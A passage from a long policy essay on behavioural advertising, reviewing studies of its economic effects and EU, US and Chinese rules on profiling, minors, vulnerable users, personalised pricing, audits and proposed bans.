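A relevant advertisement may still be a poor deal. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2023) found that targeted advertisements led people to lower-quality sellers and higher prices than a search for competing products did. One plausible reason is that a seller who pays $38 for each added customer has to recover the money. But the study did not compare profiled with unprofiled advertising, and people can search only for things they already know they want.

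If publishers and apps earned less, users might also lose free services. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, compared Apple's App Store with Google Play around the time Apple introduced its tracking prompt. The number of apps in Apple's store dipped but quickly recovered, and neither ratings nor the number of reviews changed meaningfully. However, developers could still earn money from Android users and target iPhone users in other ways.

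### One firm losing data, or all of them

An experiment that makes a few people untrackable can overstate what a website would lose if everyone were untrackable. Suppose advertisers have $100 to spend on 100 visitors to a news site, an average of $1 per visitor. Ten visitors become untrackable, and advertisers now pay $1.05 for each of the other 90 but only $0.55 for each of the ten. An experiment would correctly show that an untrackable visitor earns the site 48% less than a trackable one, yet the site still receives $100 (90 × 1.05 + 10 × 0.55). If all 100 became untrackable and advertisers still had $100 to spend, the average price would return to $1. The site would lose money only if advertisers cut their budgets, for instance because advertising there was no longer profitable.

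A general limit on profiling could cost advertisers less or more than the experiments suggest. A shoe shop that loses its data alone has to bid against rivals who still know which visitors are runners, but if the rivals lose theirs too, the shop competes on equal terms. However, a general limit would also remove the data from other advertisers' pixels, which still improved Meta's predictions in the 2021 experiment.

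Economists disagree about what happens to an industry when its advertising becomes less effective. If advertisements mostly move customers from one firm to another, weaker advertising saves everybody money and prices may fall. If they mostly bring in new customers, the market shrinks, some firms close, and the rest can charge more. *Digital Advertising and Market Structure* (Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues, 2025) compared the tenth of American industries most exposed to Apple's prompt with the tenth least exposed. Exposure was the share of an industry's Meta advertising that had gone to people who later refused tracking, which was 65% for clothing retailers and 31% for esports. Relative to the least exposed industries, the most exposed cut their spending on Meta by about 28%, their number of business establishments fell by 1%, and their prices rose by 2.9%.

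That supports the exchange view, and it is the closest any of these studies comes to whole industries losing data together. However, prices in 2021 and 2022 were rising quickly and at different speeds in different industries, for reasons such as shipping costs, and a comparison of clothing with telephone services may have picked up some of that. Every study also left part of the market with its data:

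| Study | Who lost data | Who kept it | Source of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wernerfelt and colleagues | Each campaign, for 5% of its audience | The rest of the market | Meta |
| Ravichandran and Korula | A small random share of visitors | All other visitors | Google |
| Marotta and colleagues | Sellers of the 9% of views without a cookie | Sellers of the other 91% | A media company |
| Kircher and colleagues | Advertisers reaching iPhone users | Advertisers reaching Android and most desktop users | An unnamed advertising-services company |
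| Aridor and colleagues | Shops dependent on Meta | Shops using other channels, especially Google | Grips Intelligence and an unnamed company |
| Deisenroth and colleagues | Heavily exposed industries | Less exposed industries | Meta and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics |

Several of these studies also share an author. Nils Wernerfelt, a former Meta employee, worked on all three that used Meta's records. Alessandro Acquisti worked on those of the media company, the iPhone cookies, the App Store and the quality of advertised products. LaMontagne's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising* reports that Acquisti has argued to the US Federal Trade Commission that regulators' usual methods underestimate the harm from behavioural advertising. The large cost estimates come mostly from research that used the platforms' data, and the small ones mostly from Acquisti's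 research, so work by people outside both groups would be especially valuable.

The case of children's videos on YouTube is closer to a general ban, because American privacy rules ended targeted advertising on them for every advertiser at once. Kircher and colleagues cite research that found a considerable fall in the supply of such videos. They suggest that losses last when companies cannot replace the technology or move their budgets to people they can still track. YouTube also switched off comments and notifications on these videos, so the loss of targeted advertising may not explain the whole fall.

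In a better natural experiment, one country would ban profile-based advertising on every platform and device from a set date, while similar countries would not. Researchers would compare total advertising budgets (including television and print), publishers' total income, the number of small firms opening and closing, consumer prices and subscription prices. They could also repeat the Facebook offer in each country to learn whether people valued the service more or less after the ban. They would need to track these measures for at least two years, since the iPhone price gap took about nine months to close. Regulators would also have to check that companies had not switched to fingerprinting.

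If only one country banned profiling, advertisers might move their budgets abroad, which would make the loss at home look larger than it was. The estimate would be more reliable if several countries adopted the ban in different years. If publishers' income recovered even though nobody could track their readers, most of Google's 52% would have been money that advertisers had moved from one reader to another. The defenders of the exchange would have been right about the cost if small firms closed and prices rose in each country soon after its ban.

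## Legal limits, their enforcement and proposals that go further

No government has yet banned profile-based advertising outright. Legislators have instead limited the data a company may feed into a profile, the people it may target, the techniques it may use on them and the prices it may set. A company could probably obey all of these rules and still show Dana the same betting advertisement.

### Limits on data

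Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data, such as data on health, religion or sexuality. The ban has covered all but the smallest platforms since February 2024. It applies even if the person consents, whereas the GDPR lets companies use such data with explicit consent. Campaign groups complained in 2024 that advertisers on LinkedIn could target the members of particular groups, and joining a group for gay professionals, for example, may indicate a person's sexuality. Because of the ban, LinkedIn withdrew the option in the EU that June.

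Companies seldom ask people about such matters, but the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the law also protects facts a company could infer. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish their partners' names, and held that a name which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is special-category data. In the July 2023 case about Meta, it applied similar reasoning to browsing. If someone visits a dating site for gay people and a platform links the visit to their account, the platform is handling sensitive data, even if the inference is wrong and the platform never meant to draw it. In October 2024 the court held that an order for non-prescription medicine from an online pharmacy is health data, even though the customer might be buying it for somebody else.

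Read literally, these rulings would make almost any behavioural record sensitive. Likes for Britney Spears helped the model built by Kosinski and colleagues to tell gay men from straight men, so a list of favourite singers gives some indication of sexual orientation. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that a separate category of sensitive data therefore makes little sense, and that the law should focus on the harm a particular use may cause. Regulators have not drawn that conclusion. Dana's four betting videos show an interest in betting but don't indicate an illness. A record of someone who deposits money every night and has twice asked a bookmaker to lock her account is much closer to health data. The gambler's undecided claim against Sky Betting and Gaming depends partly on whether such records fall into that category.

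On the day of the pharmacy ruling, the court also held that a platform may not use all the data it has collected about a person for advertising without limits on time or type of data. The half-life in Dana's profile is therefore partly a legal matter in the EU, although the court did not specify how long a platform may use the data.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In January 2024 the FTC used this power against X-Mode Social and InMarket, two companies that gathered phone locations through apps. It alleged that X-Mode had sold a clinical research firm a list of people in Columbus, Ohio, who had visited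 certain medical specialists and then a pharmacy. It also alleged that InMarket had sorted people into almost 2,000 groups, one of them called "wealthy and not healthy". In December 2024 the FTC took action against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. It alleged that Mobilewalla had bid in advertising auctions and kept data about people even when it lost.

The resulting orders restrict the sale of data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches, but each binds only the company it names. California's register lists more than 500 data brokers.

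State laws reach further. About twenty states have general privacy laws, most of which let people opt out of targeted advertising and require consent for sensitive data. Maryland has banned the sale of sensitive data outright since October 2025. Washington's health data law expressly covers facts that a company infers from other information, including by machine learning. California residents can now send a single deletion request to all registered brokers, which had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. California's attorney general also reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline in 2025, partly because it had passed advertisers the titles of articles that suggested a reader had just received a diagnosis, a practice very similar to that of the chatbots that sent conversation titles to trackers.

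### Protected people

The DSA also bans platforms from showing profile-based advertisements to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18 (Article 28(2)). Both this rule and the ban on using special-category data cover only services that publish what their users post, such as social networks and marketplaces. Neither applies to a shop selling its own goods or a bookmaker sending emails.

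The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would extend both bans. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that binds companies directly in every member state. Article 12 would stop any trader from targeting advertisements through profiling that uses special-category data, or when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Platforms that the DSA already covers would stay under the DSA. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, had recommended almost the same rule on minors in February, to put other online traders on the same footing as platforms.

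Neither law gives a percentage for "reasonable certainty". Suppose a shop's software flags 1,000 customers as probably under 18 and is right about 700 of them. If reasonable certainty means 90%, the shop may go on profiling all 1,000, including the 700 children. If it means 50%, the shop must stop profiling all of them, and 300 adults will see less relevant advertisements. Wrongly treating adults as children does much less harm than profiling children, which is a reason to set the threshold low. But under the proposal, traders need not process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, so a shop without such software would rarely be certain about anyone. Maryland's law closes part of this gap by banning targeted advertising to people whom a company knew or should have known to be under 18, so a toy shop could not escape the ban by ignoring obvious signs of a customer's age.

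The proposal does much less for vulnerable adults. The European Parliament briefing *Digital Fairness Act*, published before the proposal, listed personalised practices that exploit vulnerabilities among the problems for the law to solve. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain that ban, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. A bookmaker could therefore pick out adults who gamble heavily and advertise to them without breaking Article 12, unless its data counted as health data.

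Such a bookmaker might still break the Act's general rule against unfair practices. Authorities can judge the fairness of a practice that targets vulnerable people from those people's point of view instead of the average consumer's. The old directive defined vulnerability by "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the proposal refers to disability, age, credulity or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that vulnerability alone would apparently no longer be enough. Someone whose partner has just died would gain protection that the old list did not clearly offer, but the circumstances of someone who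 is merely tired and worried about rent might not count as grave enough.

### Banned techniques

The EU's AI Act bans nine practices. The first two listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerability, and both bans have applied since February 2025.

Article 5(1)(a) bans selling or using an AI system that relies on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the system aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or actually does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, the Danish regulator's guidance,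 divides the ban into six conditions and warns that they are hard to separate in practice.

Article 5(1)(b) applies, whatever technique is used, when an AI system exploits a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation and materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets financially desperate people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. Addiction isn't a listed vulnerability, so an addicted gambler would have to argue that addiction counts as a disability or that debt has put him in a specific economic situation.

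Harm can be significant because it is serious for one person or because it affects many, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's one-page guide *Forbudt brug af AI*. The agency's companion guide on vulnerability adds that a risk of such harm is enough.

Unlike Susser and colleagues' philosophical definition of manipulation, which requires intention but no harm, the AI Act requires harm and can cover a system that distorts behaviour without anyone intending it to. If the technique is manipulative but not deceptive, however, the technique itself must be purposeful. An authority must also show that the person would otherwise have decided differently, and this incremental effect is hard to measure in advertising.

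The best evidence in each of the two fields meets only one half of the test. The chatbot that promoted sponsored books clearly changed what people chose, but choosing a less suitable novel is not significant harm. The British gambler lost a great deal of money, but no court has found that the emails made him gamble more. A ban that requires both changed behaviour and significant harm in the same case will be difficult to enforce without experiments that only the companies can run.

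### Personal prices

Article 13 of the Digital Fairness Act would ban personalised pricing based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders could still charge other adults personalised prices. For example, a delivery company might learn that Dana never compares restaurants after eleven at night and add €2 to her late orders. The company would know when she is easy to overcharge but not that she is vulnerable, so Article 13 probably would not apply.

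EU law sets a few limits on personalised pricing. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that anti-discrimination rules prevent companies from using characteristics such as race or sex to set prices. The GDPR's rights over automated decisions apply only when the effects are serious, so they are unlikely to cover an extra €2 on a meal. Since 2022, EU traders have also had to tell customers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price.

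New York adopted the same idea in stronger words. Since November 2025, shops that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price have had to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Retailers sued, arguing that the state was forcing them to speak, and lost in a federal district court. The notice gives shoppers a reason to look elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether they are paying more or less than other customers. Bills introduced in California and Colorado in 2025 would have banned the practice instead of requiring a notice, but neither became law that year.

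The FTC has acted to restrict the supply of data used for pricing. It accused General Motors of collecting records of drivers' hard braking and late-night journeys and selling them to companies whose reports insurers used to set premiums. An order that became final in January 2026 bars General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. It does not cover other carmakers, so their drivers have to rely on other laws.

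China's rules on personalised prices protect all customers, whether or not they are vulnerable. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair and forbids companies to use them to impose unreasonable differences in price. Companies that market to people by automated means must also offer a version that ignores their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. The law responded to anger over "big data killing the familiar", the popular name for charging loyal customers more than new ones. As in other countries, customers struggle to prove that they were overcharged because they see only their own price. Companies can also argue that a difference is reasonable because it is a new-customer discount.

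### Reactions to the Digital Fairness Act

In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, welcomed the proposal the day before its publication. BEUC had wanted more on profiling. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked for apps and websites that do not personalise by default, and for a ban on any personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. The checklist mentioned commercial profiles with keywords such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior".

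German digital-rights journalists were harsher. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, complains that the Act treats personalised advertising too gently. Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, argues that the Commission has missed an opportunity to deal with tracking and the data trade, which he considers the biggest problem in digital consumer protection. Reporters at his outlet, netzpolitik.org, had found an advertising marketplace with a category for gambling addiction and traced the movements of senior EU officials in location data supposedly collected for advertising.

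The Commission's own evidence supports Dachwitz's complaint. *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), a 570-page report commissioned by the Commission, appeared two weeks before the proposal. The study concludes that the online advertising market harms advertisers and publishers as well as citizens, that transparency has improved only piecemeal, and that filling gaps in EU law could make the market safer and more competitive.

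Industry groups had argued against any new act. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, called in *Digital fairness* (2025) for enforcement of existing laws instead, as did IAB Europe. EDRi (2026) bases its demands partly on records of enforcement failures in several member states, so both sides hold that authorities have not applied existing law. The Digital Fairness Act addresses this partly by changing who enforces. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission wants a regulation instead of a directive because it can only enforce provisions that bind companies directly. It could then investigate the most widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

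A second industry argument is that special rules for vulnerable people would reduce privacy. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), by CIPL, a policy institute that works with large companies, made this argument before the proposal and warned that such rules would also be redundant. A company cannot spare people with a gambling problem unless it first works out who they are. The Commission seems to have accepted the worry, since Articles 12 and 13 require no extra data. But the bookmaker in the British case already held enough data to identify its most valuable gamblers. A rule could bar such a company from using certain signals in its marketing, such as rising deposits or a request to lock the account, without requiring it to diagnose anybody.

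The two sides also disagree about how much is at stake. The impact assessment estimates that the whole package could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, as Domínguez de Olazábal reports. That figure includes the value of lost time and covers practices from subscription traps to addictive design, so it doesn't measure the effect of the profiling rules alone. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

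### Whether the bans work

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested the ban on profiling minors on TikTok. In December 2025 they ran pairs of automated accounts through internet connections in Germany. In each pair, one account had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, and both had the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). For ten days each account spent an hour a day on TikTok's main feed, watching, liking and bookmarking videos on its topic and skipping the rest.

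An AI model then sorted the 7,095 videos, separating formal advertisements, which companies pay TikTok to show, from other commercial videos, in which a brand promotes itself or a creator promotes a product for reward. Human reviewers checked 113 videos and agreed with the model about nine times in ten.

| Account | Formal advertisements | On the account's topic | Other commercial videos | On the account's topic |
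|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, aged 16 | 21 | 1 | 148 | 136 |
| Beauty, aged 21 | 6 | 2 | 240 | 154 |
| Fitness, aged 17 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 40 |
| Fitness, aged 20 | 301 | 58 | 233 | 214 |
| Gaming, aged 16 | 7 | 3 | 44 | 41 |
| Gaming, aged 21 | 208 | 49 | 93 | 82 |

Some topics are popular with everybody, so the researchers subtracted a baseline. Beauty videos made up 92% of the other commercial videos shown to the teenage beauty fan and 6% of those shown to the other two teenage accounts, a difference of 86 percentage points. The difference ranged from 84 to 93 points across the three teenage accounts, compared with only 10 to 16 points for the formal advertisements that adults saw.

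The DSA does not cover most of this because it defines an advertisement as something that a platform is paid to promote. A teenager's feed can therefore be full of videos by creators paid to promote face creams without containing any advertisements in the legal sense. Creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 such videos shown to the teenage accounts. TikTok must provide a labelling tool, but in the researchers' reading it has no direct duty to act when creators ignore it.

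Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban for formal advertisements. It showed fewer of them to teenagers overall, but the evidence that it did not profile teenagers is thin. The teenage accounts saw 28 formal advertisements in total. Three of the seven shown to the gaming account matched its interest, which is significantly above the baseline but too few to rely on. If TikTok had matched advertisements to teenagers about as closely as to adults, with 20% on topic against a baseline of 9%, a study would need roughly 160 advertisements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. At the rate these accounts received them, that would take around 34 teenage accounts for ten days.

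The finding about other commercial videos is much stronger, but it is more about the feed than the advertising. The accounts liked every video they saw on their topic, so TikTok showed them more of it, and some of those videos were commercial. TikTok could reply that a girl who likes make-up videos is getting what she asked for, but the researchers argue that she often cannot tell that someone has paid for the recommendation, and that the reasons for the ban apply whether the money goes to TikTok or to the creator. They propose defining an advertisement by its commercial purpose, requiring platforms to find and correct missing labels, and extending the ban on profiling minors to everything the new definition covers.

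On influencer marketing, the Digital Fairness Act would require only labelling, and would place the duty on influencers and the brands that hire them. Article 11 would make influencers mark each paid message as an "advertisement" or a "commercial collaboration". The DSA's narrow definition would still apply to profiling by platforms, so a properly labelled face cream video could still reach a 16-year-old because she watches a lot of beauty videos.

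The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay an independent firm to audit them every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), by Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, examined the first reports, from late 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It found that auditors assessed the same duties inconsistently and with little technical depth. The firms used a standard that grew out of financial auditing, in which an auditor reads documents, interviews managers, watches a procedure and confirms that controls exist. That works for a ledger, which stays the same unless somebody changes it, but a feed differs for each user and changes whenever the model is retrained. An auditor could correctly confirm that a setting excludes minors from targeted advertising without discovering what a 16-year-old sees.

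Auditors who rely on a platform's own explanations can also reach wrong conclusions. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for showing 34% of the videos that certain accounts saw, although those accounts had never commented on anything. The audited company also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

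The DSA requires the largest platforms to keep public advertising archives, which outsiders can use, but these have problems too. RETAIL-NEWS's *Werbearchive großer Plattformen fallen bei Transparenzprüfung durch* (2026) reports that the German consumer federation vzbv found faults in the archives of seven large platforms, including unreliable search functions, and called on the Commission to enforce the rules. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its advertising archive.

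Enforcement of the AI Act's bans has barely begun. Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen has carried out telemarketing inspections, but these may not have concerned the treatment of customers. A call centre could break the ban on exploiting vulnerability if its software helps salespeople take advantage of confused elderly customers, but it could also break a separate ban on inferring emotions at work if the software reads the salespeople's moods.

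PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026) describes a formal warning to Myndoor, a company near Milan whose software estimated workers' stress from their Slack and Microsoft Teams messages. Italy's data protection authority invoked both the GDPR and the AI Act but imposed no fine. Bans on reading emotions are easier to apply than bans on manipulation, because the regulator only has to establish what the software does, not that it changed anyone's decision or caused harm.

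### What researchers propose

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would apply to high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage someone's reputation and are hard to verify, especially when they are used for important decisions. A company would have to justify in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and how accurate the method is. The person could then challenge the result. The label that marks Dana as possibly short of money would probably fail at each step, since late-night viewing is weak evidence of anyone's finances.

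The proposal is hard to apply because many systems never record an inference. The advertising auction needs only an estimate, such as a 2% chance that Dana will click, so the platform can truthfully deny having concluded anything about her. A supporter could answer that the duty should depend on what the prediction is used for. A company that uses behaviour to place gambling or loan advertisements would have to justify each kind of data in the model, and show regulators how often its advertisements reach people with a known gambling problem or unmanageable debts. Most advertising would be unaffected, which may be the proposal's main attraction.

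Other scholars would instead regulate the relationship between company and user. Jack Balkin, an American constitutional lawyer, argued in 2016 that online companies should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who also hold people's secrets. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, develops the idea into a duty that would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Under this duty, a bookmaker could not use data about a customer's habits to bring him back after a heavy loss, and a chatbot could not quietly favour a sponsor's product. Nobody would have to prove that the practice had changed the customer's behaviour.

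Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company that depends on targeted advertising cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They argued that a strict duty of loyalty would end the business, while a loose one would only make it look better. Defenders answer that directors must obey the law before they serve shareholders, and that doctors earn money from patients but still may not sell them needless operations. This deals with the conflict in principle, but courts would still have to decide what is in someone's best interests. Specific rules against the worst practices, such as marketing to people who have asked a bookmaker to stop them gambling, would give courts a clearer starting point.

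Better access for independent researchers would make the other rules enforceable, though it would not stop any practice by itself. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under the DSA. Solarova and colleagues want the yearly audits to include tests with simulated users, like the one on TikTok. They are not neutral, since they have developed such tests themselves, but the TikTok test revealed something that a check of the platform's formal duties would have missed.

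Platforms object that outsiders could expose users' data, as happened when Cambridge Analytica got Facebook data from an academic who had collected it through a personality quiz. Simulated accounts avoid the problem because they contain no real person's data, and researchers can analyse real records inside a secure system without taking copies away. Platforms have also cited privacy to resist scrutiny that users had agreed to. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser plug-in to share the political advertisements they saw. European law now gives some protection to such research when it concerns serious risks, but American researchers still depend largely on the platforms' tolerance.

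The most far-reaching proposal is to end profile-based advertising and leave only contextual advertising. The Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, a 2022 US bill, would have done roughly this, with an exception for targeting by broad location, but Congress never passed it. Under such a ban, Dana would see betting advertisements beside articles on betting and not in the middle of her evening. Lookalike audiences would disappear, and brokers would lose many of their customers. A ban would also be easier to enforce than a rule about harm, because a regulator would not have to prove what an advertisement did to anyone.

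The main objection is cost, and studies of advertisers offer it some support, particularly for small firms that find their customers through Meta. Supporters can reply that those studies mostly examined cases where some companies lost data that their competitors kept. A general ban would also face a constitutional objection in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling doctors' prescribing records for marketing, because it restricted speech, and advertisers would cite that decision against a ban.

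A ban would also be less effective in a chatbot than on a website, because the current conversation can reveal someone's gambling debts even without a profile. Legislators would have to add a rule about sensitive conversations, or make OpenAI's existing promise to keep advertisements out of them a legal duty that testers could check.

A narrower ban could cover only products whose keenest customers are often the ones at risk, such as gambling, high-cost loans and weight-loss treatments. The physiotherapist in Dana's town could still find injured runners, and most shops would be unaffected. Bookmakers would object that they had lost a legal way to reach willing adults, as many of their customers are, but they could still advertise during football matches, where everyone sees the same ads. The rule would need a firm list of products, because lenders would have an incentive to relabel their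 loans to avoid the ban.
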